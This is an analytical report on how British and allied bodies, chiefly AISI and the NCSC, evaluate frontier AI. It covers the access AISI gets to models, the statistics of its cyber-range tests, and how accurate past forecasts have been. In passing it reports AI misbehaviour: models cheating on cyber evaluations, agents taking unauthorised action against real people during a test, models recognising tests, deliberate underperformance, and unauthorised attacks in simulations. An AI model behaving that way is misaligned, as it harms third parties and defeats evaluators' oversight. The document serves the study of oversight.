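AISI is part of the government but is not a regulator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models.

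CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like AISI, it relies on agreements with companies, and the two have often worked together. *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's blog index, lists joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

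In 2026 the White House added tests of its own. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability by 3 August, but did not immediately say how they would measure or report the results. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not published the framework, which makes the method hard for outsiders to check.

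The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

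These powers are much stronger on paper than Britain's, but they are for establishing whether a company has broken the law, whereas AISI tries to find out what a model can do, ideally early enough to change it. The Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when AISI does its best-known work.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but considered it too powerful for general release, so this was a pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model before the public can use it. The numbers below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, unless another source is named.

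The first step is access to the model, which Anthropic gave AISI early, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's published account does not include the date or terms of the handover, so outsiders cannot tell how many days the testers had or whether Anthropic could comment on the findings before publication.

Then the testers choose a risk. They chose cyberattacks, which AISI had been tracking since 2023 and for which it had results from many earlier models. Hacking also suits testing unusually well, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. (It is much harder to check whether a model has given useful help with a biological weapon, since nobody may carry out the plan.)

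The simpler of AISI's two kinds of task was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AISI's suite has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, and that two security companies helped write the advanced ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

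The harder type of test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must take over from start to finish. This range, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps over ten attempts includes three complete runs, which account for 96 of the 220 total steps. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than a typical attempt by Opus 4.6. Much of the gap between the two models therefore came from the runs in which Mythos Preview got past a difficult stretch and then continued to the end.

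Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. AISI explicitly told the model to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, and AISI expected them to improve further with a higher one, so the figures are closer to a minimum than a maximum. In another 2026 study, AISI found that raising the limit changed how fast the best models seemed to be advancing, which complicates comparisons over time.

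AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. This is a useful comparison, but AISI published no range for the estimate, and a skilled attacker who knew this kind of network might need much less time.

Reporting to the company and to ministers is the least visible step, and AISI's account of the test covers neither. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. AISI presumably told the developers about them, since there would be little point in finding them otherwise. Ministers hear from AISI directly. In late November its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk that AI would advance faster than people's ability to control it.

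In publishing the results, AISI noted that the simulated network had no defenders and few security tools, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside the network, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

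### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's long-run success rate. If a model succeeds in seven of them, its long-run rate could still be only 50 per cent, because a model with that rate would succeed seven or more times in about one in six sets of ten attempts.

A standard way to express this uncertainty is to keep every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. (The figure 1.96 is what gives 95 per cent confidence.) For ten attempts the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), so the limits are the solutions of

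(0.7 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/10

Multiplying out gives 1.384*p*² − 1.784*p* + 0.49 = 0, and the solutions are about 0.40 and 0.89, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 40 to 89 per cent. With ten times as many attempts, 70 successes in 100, it would run from 60 to 78 per cent, a little over a third as wide.

The same calculation for Mythos Preview's three successes in ten gives 11 to 60 per cent. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), for which the interval is 31 to 83 per cent. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time, so the results on "The Last Ones" alone are weak evidence that the model had improved. The evidence looks much stronger with the "Cooling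 Tower" cyber range included, because the newer version completed it in three attempts out of ten and no model had completed it before.

This uncertainty matters less when the question is whether the model is dangerous to weak systems, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an 11 per cent chance, five independent attempts succeed at least once 44 per cent of the time, and at 60 per cent per attempt they almost always do. At either end of the interval, a company with a network like the simulated one is at risk, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts. So AISI could fairly conclude from ten runs that the model was dangerous to such systems.

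Ten runs are much less useful for showing that a model is safe. By the same formula, a model that fails all ten may still have a true success rate of up to 28 per cent.

The interval also covers only random variation between runs. It leaves out errors that arise if the simulated network doesn't resemble a real one or if the testers didn't prompt the model in the best way. These errors are probably larger, and no simple formula accounts for them.

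### What the main methods measure

Automated tasks like the capture-the-flag challenges measure separate skills. They are cheap to run, repeatable and easy to score, so testers can compare dozens of models. But a model can score well for the wrong reasons, such as having seen the answers in its training data or cheating. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform that grades models on exclusive data, and avoiding the first problem is presumably one of its attractions. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability, so testers now have to read records of what a model did as well as its score.

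Long simulated exercises such as the cyber ranges test whether a model can combine many skills and recover from mistakes, which is closer to what an attacker or an employee does. They take much longer to build, so testers have few of them, and a result can depend heavily on one awkward step, as it did with "Cooling Tower". They also need a secure place to run. In 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself, and by October it had changed the security of its testing systems.

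A model can recognise even a realistic simulation as a test, and could then behave differently. In another AISI experiment, an AI agent in a closed test environment inferred which organisation was running it and who one of the human operators was. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

Trials with novices measure whether a model makes an unskilled person more capable of harm, for which the other methods give only indirect evidence. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group may use the internet, and the other may also use the model. The difference between their success rates, often called "uplift", is the estimate of how much the model helps.

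These trials answer the question ministers most want answered, but they need a lot of people. Suppose that 10 of 100 volunteers succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is 5 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14, so the model might have no effect or might more than double the success rate. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, researchers would need nearly 700 people per group. The company would probably have released a newer model by the time they had recruited and trained that many people.

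Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Skilled testers try to get forbidden help from the model, and record how much time and expertise they needed and how widely the weakness applies. These tests can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it works, because a cleverer or more patient attacker might succeed where the testers gave up. AISI's study of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 combined a safeguards assessment with cyber tests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

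Safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In October 2026 AISI studied protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked and did little harm to the models' other abilities, but AISI found that further training might restore the dangerous ones.

AISI also runs newer tests of what a model does without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These tests are the hardest to interpret, because testers use them to predict behaviour in situations they have only imagined.

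### A panel of a hundred, and a panel of forty

The International AI Safety Report came out of the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

In the International AI Safety Report, a team of writers summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and what might reduce that harm. An advisory panel, nominated by more than thirty countries and by international bodies including the EU and the UN, comments on the drafts, as do other specialists. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The writers have the final say on the content and make no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, the writers are supposed to record the disagreement without resolving it.

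Lighthill, by contrast, spent thirty-nine days reading and asking questions, then wrote down what he thought. A panel of this size would have consulted the leading American researchers, which he did not do, and would have been much less likely to include his theory about why men build robots.

Lighthill's report made an argument that people could attack, and Sutherland and McCarthy could show exactly where its three categories went wrong because one man had drawn and defended them. It is harder to argue with a hundred people who have agreed on a description of the evidence, and their agreement may partly reflect whom the governments nominated. The panel's members also mostly work on AI or its risks, whereas the SRC chose Lighthill because he had no stake in the field. Neither choice removes bias, since an outsider can have firm opinions about what research is for, as British roboticists found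 with Lighthill.

The panel is also slow. The 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not cover the model that most alarmed governments that spring. AISI could test the model within weeks, but only for one of the many kinds of risk the panel covers. Officials need both, because the panel's work alone would usually leave them a few months behind.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It is to publish a yearly summary of policy-relevant research without recommending policies. Unlike Bengio's panel, it answers to an assembly in which nearly every country has a vote. This gives it a better claim to speak for countries without an AI industry, but probably makes it harder to agree on blunt findings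 about particular companies or governments.

### Who grants access

AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not receive it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them.

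The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on computer security. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports a senior official's explanation that the developers were American and that the White House had treated each new frontier model the same way. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before allies saw the models. Burnham and President Trump met in New York on the day the new models came out.

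The administration then changed its mind, as the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access, and argue that AISI can no longer take its privileged position for granted.

The gap was short, and AISI kept working, publishing its study of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the dispute. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It did so with the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. But a company or a foreign government can take away AISI's chance to find a problem before a model is released to the public.

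So the law that the Commons committee wants would not entirely solve Britain's problem. It could bind a company that sells its models in Britain, but if the American government told the same company to wait, the company would have to decide which government to disobey, and most of its staff and computers are in the United States. The EU has the same difficulty, though its market is larger and would be more expensive for a company to leave.

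### Who pays, and who may publish

Taxpayers fund AISI, so it is financially more independent of AI companies than a commercial auditor is, but it still has ties to them. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It recruited some of its first senior staff from DeepMind, and it pays less than the companies do, so some of its testers will presumably work for them later. Anthropic is also a partner in AISI's grant programme for research on controlling AI, which had raised £27 million by February 2026.

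This closeness helps because testers who know how companies build models ask better questions, and companies are more likely to give people they trust access to a model. But testers who depend on being invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, and nobody can tell from the published results how often they have done so.

There is also a bias towards alarming findings. An institute that studies dangerous AI gets more attention, and probably more money, when AI looks dangerous. The Budget of November 2026 put a further £500 million towards a group of measures that included testing frontier models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Lighthill, by contrast, received £491.40 whatever he concluded. A company may welcome an alarming result too, since a government's finding that its model can take over a network is evidence that the model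 is very capable.

AISI deserves credit for being open about its own failures. It reported that its agents had acted against real people, which was embarrassing for a safety body, and in October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved as it did in that incident. However, it has no public schedule of its tests, so readers cannot tell which ones it has run but not published. Publishing a schedule would be an easy improvement.

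The decision to publish the letter to the Prime Minister was political. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, and quoted it to a committee of MPs on 30 November, before it came out. In one passage he read, AISI's directors said that on the current course AI could outrun people's ability to control it, but that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. If a Prime Minister had wanted to keep such a letter private, the directors, who are officials, would have had little choice but to comply.

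Companies can also limit publication. At the same meeting, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that produced *Guardrails for growth*, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. His transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) does not name the evaluator. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help attackers. But the company decides what counts as sensitive, and it has other reasons to leave things out.

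### From "safety" to "security"

The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the United States also dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name.

AISI's work changed less than its new name suggested. It had tested models for cyber, chemical and biological risks in May 2024, so most of its main programme already fitted the new title. After the change it did more work on crime, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But it also continued to study whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people and whether they flatter their users, none of which is security in the ordinary sense. British AI researchers had made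 a similar change in 1981, when they found it prudent to call their subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

The new name did not change AISI's legal position, but it may have made the argument for independence slightly harder. Once a government describes frontier models as a matter of national security, it is natural for the country that makes them to insist on seeing them first, and the White House made that argument in September.

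## How accurate have official assessments of frontier AI been?

Official assessors of frontier AI have usually been right about the direction of change but have underestimated its speed, especially in hacking. They have also overstated some risks. In 2023 British officials expected AI's danger to politics to become as serious as its danger to computer security by 2025, and that does not seem to have happened. Many other official statements can't be scored because they gave no date or were hedged so heavily that no outcome could contradict them.

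### The documents

The British government published a set of papers just before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, argued that he had to be honest with people about the risks, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Officials presented the main paper, *Frontier AI*, as a discussion paper, not policy, and eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, commented on it.

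A companion paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is much easier to score. It draws on intelligence assessments, covers only about 18 months ahead, and uses a probability yardstick that gives each phrase a numerical range. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "highly likely" 80 to 90, and "almost certain" 95 or more.

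The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the same yardstick. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covers the following two years, and in May 2025 it published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.

The International AI Safety Reports contain much less that can be checked for accuracy. The *International AI safety report* (2025) concluded that a wide range of trajectories was possible for general-purpose AI. This conclusion was honest, since the experts disagreed, but it is consistent with almost anything that has happened since. The interim updates mostly describe recent research. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), for example, covers technical safeguards and risk management.

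AISI warned readers not to treat its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, as a forecast. But the report included growth rates that anyone planning ahead would naturally extend, so it is fair to ask whether they held.

### Ten claims

| Claim | Made by | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is unlikely to slow by 2025 | UK government, October 2023 | It did not slow | Right |
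| Open-source models are highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | UK government, October 2023 | They stayed months behind | Right |
| Generative AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | UK government, October 2023 | Attackers automated 80–90% of one campaign in late 2025 | Right, narrowly |
| AI's risks to politics will become as significant as its digital risks by 2025 | UK government, October 2023 | The best evidence of harm is in hacking | Overstated |
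| Dependence on physical supplies will almost certainly still hinder terrorists who use AI, to 2025 | UK government, October 2023 | No publicly known attack overcame it | Right |
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | NCSC, January 2024 | Serious incidents rose, then fell | Probably right, but AI's part is unclear |
| AI will give attackers little or no help in moving through a network within two years | NCSC, January 2024 | By April 2026 a model could take over a small, weak network unaided | Too low |
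| To 2027, AI will highly likely improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones | NCSC, May 2025 | Most successful attacks still use familiar methods | Right so far |
| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 | Two models took over a better-defended test network unaided | Too low on ability, open on real attacks |
| The length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles about every eight months | AISI, December 2025 | AISI revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models beat that | Too slow |

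Five of these claims have both a probability and a reasonably clear outcome, so they can have a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Taking the middle of each range, the officials score

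(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.025² + 0.025²) / 5 ≈ 0.04

This score looks excellent, but the questions were fairly easy. Few people who followed AI in 2023 expected open models to overtake commercial ones within two years. The calculation also omits the claim about politics, because officials gave it no probability. One bad miss would change the score a lot. If the NCSC's forecast about automated attacks counts as wrong, it adds 0.7² to the sum and raises the average to about 0.12.

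### Hacking

In January 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would bring more and worse cyberattacks, a claim so broad that it is hard to prove right or wrong. Later that year NCSC (2024) reported that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, but the centre was assessing its own forecast. Its count of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 a year later. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the count then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026. The counts include every serious incident, whether or not AI played a part, and depend on how staff classify incidents. They do at least show that serious attacks have not risen steadily as models have improved.

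The forecast that attackers would keep to familiar methods has been more accurate. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through phishing, misuse of valid accounts, remote access services, or flaws in software exposed to the internet.

The NCSC's more detailed predictions were less accurate. In January 2024 it published a table of how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack over the next two years. It expected AI to give states and organised criminals "minimal uplift" in lateral movement (getting from one computer in a network to the others) and novices none. During those two years, Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts. Three months after that period ended, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated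 takeover of a company network that began with the attacker already inside. Neither case shows what novices were doing with AI, but skilled attackers were clearly getting more than minimal help.

The espionage campaign also came close to disproving the 2023 forecast that AI would not fully automate hacking by 2025, but people still did 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

In May 2025 the NCSC repeated the forecast, but only for "advanced" attacks up to 2027, and added that skilled people would need to stay involved. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than the earlier ones and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The testers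 had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public could not necessarily get the same results. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The NCSC did not define "advanced", so whether its May 2025 forecast has failed depends on the definition used. One possible definition is OpenAI's "Critical" level, which includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached that level. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, later reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On the strictest reading of "advanced", the NCSC could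 still be right at the end of 2027, but its statement that skilled people must stay involved is already out of date for moderately defended networks.

### Politics, biology and autonomy

Officials overstated the danger to politics, at least in Britain as of 2025. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. It then ran an experiment in which chatbots and ordinary internet searches increased people's belief in accurate information, and reduced their belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount.

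The experiment did not test fake videos or organised disinformation, which had also worried the officials, and AISI acknowledged that other studies had found chatbots more misleading. AISI also found that larger models are more persuasive, and that the methods that make a model more persuasive tend to make it less accurate. The officials' prediction may therefore still come true, later than they expected. By the date they had given, however, hacking was causing much more visible harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report identified cybersecurity as the area with the strongest evidence of real harm from AI, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

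The 2023 paper was more careful about biology. Officials thought AI could help people gather knowledge about weapons, but that getting materials and equipment and learning the practical skills would remain obstacles. They added that these obstacles were already getting smaller.

Since then models have improved very quickly at the knowledge part. They overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the biologists. AISI also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds that the protocol was feasible were 4.7 times as high for people using a frontier model as for people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, hypothetically, a tenth of the internet group had succeeded, about a third of the model group would have.

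Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying one out. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory work resembling the steps for making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does support the officials' view that practical skill was still an obstacle in 2025. AISI reports more encouraging results for novices in its own laboratory studies, where those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But that may be because the more determined volunteers asked more questions.

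To assess autonomy for its Trends Report, AISI tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, using 11 simplified tasks such as buying computing time. The best model's success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent in the summer of 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves in the real world, and had not seen any try without being asked.

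Nothing has contradicted that narrow statement, but it gave little warning of what happened next. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents were automated but hardly advanced, and they required none of the difficult later steps on which models had done worst in AISI's self-replication tests.

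### How fast do cyber abilities double?

AISI substantially revised its estimate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains why.

A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. To estimate time horizons for hacking, AISI records how often each model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

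In November 2025 AISI put *d* at eight months, and the Trends Report described that as an upper bound. In February 2026 it calculated 4.7 months. The difference soon becomes large:

- With an eight-month doubling time, a horizon of one hour grows to 2.8 hours in a year and 8 hours in two years.
- With a 4.7-month doubling time, it grows to 5.9 hours in a year and 34 hours in two years.

A minister who planned for the first rate would expect models to handle a day's expert work after two years, but at the second rate they would handle most of a working week's.

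Some of the change probably comes from the different starting dates. The Trends Report went back to early 2023, whereas the February estimate starts in late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* likewise finds a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months for models released since 2024. AISI's estimate for the later period is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

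By the time AISI published the new figure, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both estimates. AISI did not say whether their results marked a new trend or an isolated jump, and it could no longer determine this from its tests.

### Why the estimates came out low

The hardest problem is saturation, which occurs when models do so well on a test that it stops measuring their ability. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, but this is weak evidence about long tasks in general. A model that could do only 61 per cent of such tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all six, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. AISI therefore cannot tell whether a model is fairly good at day-long tasks or almost never fails at them.

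Irregular's tests have also become too easy for the newest models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent on both its network attack and vulnerability challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94 and 85 per cent respectively. Harder tests help for a while, but two models had solved the hardest of the simulated networks AISI built after April 2026 before December.

Weak elicitation also lowers scores. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, but allows 100 million in its network simulations. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI also raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points after spending two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave the model.

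*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* suggests how much a token limit can lower a model's measured ability. When the researchers raised the limit to 10 million tokens for the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the rate the study found. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the model retried only the tasks it had failed.

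Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and AISI found a few cases of this when it examined more than 2,700 records of its past tests.

Publication also takes time. AISI calculated the 4.7-month doubling time in February and published it in May. At that rate, horizons grow by more than half in three months. The International AI Safety Report issues interim updates partly to shorten such delays, but an update on one topic leaves the rest of the yearly report unchanged.

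Some forecasts went wrong because officials had to assume that nothing surprising would happen. In January 2024 the NCSC said it was assuming no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI". It did not define a breakthrough, so nobody can say whether the reasoning models that arrived later that year were one. If they were, the NCSC's wrong forecasts don't count against it. Such a condition is reasonable in principle, but officials have to define what would trigger it.

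Other statements are so cautious that they can't be wrong. Officials wrote in 2023 that synthetic media "could comprise" a large proportion of online content by 2026. They also wrote that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge, which is true of nearly any technology and can't be tested until one does. The phrase "a realistic possibility" means roughly even odds, so a single forecast that uses it looks about equally good whatever happens.

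### Independent evaluators and forecasters

Independent evaluators broadly agree with AISI's revised figure. METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons for software tasks, suggested in March 2025 that progress might have sped up during 2024, but AISI was still publishing the eight-month doubling time nine months later. AISI calculates that METR's results now imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software since late 2024, compared with 4.7 months for hacking. This agreement would be stronger evidence if AISI had not borrowed its method from METR, since any flaw in the method would affect both estimates.

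The estimates for open models are also close. In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. On its own hacking tests, AISI later found a wider gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, which then narrowed to between four and seven. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that the open model GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind. If anything, AISI had slightly overestimated how quickly dangerous hacking abilities would spread to models anyone can download.

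Professional forecasters were no better than officials at judging the pace of progress, and sometimes much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on the future of AI and other risks. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

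Officials had an easier task because they wrote a year later, after ChatGPT, and only had to judge whether progress would slow down. Even so, they noted in their 2023 paper that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced expert expectations, and for that reason they did not predict a slowdown. The NCSC's forecasts about hacking look more like the forecasters'. It described fairly well what attackers could do at the time, but assumed that the difficult parts would stay difficult for another two years.

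### When a warning prompts precautions

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. By late September software makers had issued security updates at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin.

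The warning may have been self-defeating, or the alliance may have overstated the danger. But an update protects only those who install it, and in May 2025 the NCSC had forecast an almost certain "digital divide" between systems that kept up and many that did not. If attackers had been making heavy use of the new ability, the slow organisations should have suffered first, and the overall number of attacks should have risen despite the updates. So at least part of the quiet probably came from attackers who did not yet have the best models or had not learned to use them. (The alliance also gave no exact date, and a few months is not long for a criminal business to change its methods.)

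Forecasts about what models can do largely avoid this problem. Installing updates in hospitals does not change whether a model can take over AISI's test network, and AISI can switch off a developer's safeguards. AISI's figures are therefore easier to check than the NCSC's forecasts of harm, though harm is what the public cares about. If an assessor keeps the two kinds of claim separate, an error in one need not discredit the other.

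### The assessors' reply

The assessors could fairly answer that their main job is to tell ministers what experts know and how sure they are, rather than to predict, because ministers have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents AISI's report as a way to cut through hype and misinformation. On this view, assessors have done their job if they say that progress is fast, that the figures may be too low, and that surprises are likely, even if a particular number turns out wrong.

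That defence works quite well for the NCSC's main message. Organisations that followed its 2024 advice would have prepared for more convincing phishing and for less time to fix known flaws, both sensible priorities. The defence is weaker for the eight-month doubling time. AISI had warned that the figure was an upper bound and that its tests might underestimate models, but it published no estimate of how large the error might be, and the true rate since late 2024 was nearly twice as fast.

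Uncertainty does not excuse assessors from checking their earlier claims. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC said that it was building on the one from January 2024, but it did not say which of its earlier judgements had held. AISI did better in May 2026, when it published its old estimate beside the new one and acknowledged that two models had already exceeded both. Outsiders can check only published claims. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the warnings ministers received may have been better or worse than the public record suggests.

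The NCSC's latest forecasts have clearer outcomes. According to Constantin, the centre thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, also expects hackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by then. To check either forecast, investigators will have to establish that the attackers used AI, and criminals have little reason to leave evidence of it.

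## Do official risk assessments change what companies and governments do?

Official risk assessments have led companies to fix specific weaknesses in their models. There is much less evidence that the assessments have determined which models companies release, which laws governments pass or what most AI researchers study. Companies made the biggest decisions of 2026 themselves, and governments mostly reacted to accidents, a resignation and the companies' announcements.

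Dates help to separate what an assessment caused from what only came after it, as they did with Edinburgh's robot in 1973. A published report can't have caused a decision that a company announced before publication. But testers usually share their findings with the company before publishing them, so those findings may still have influenced the decision.

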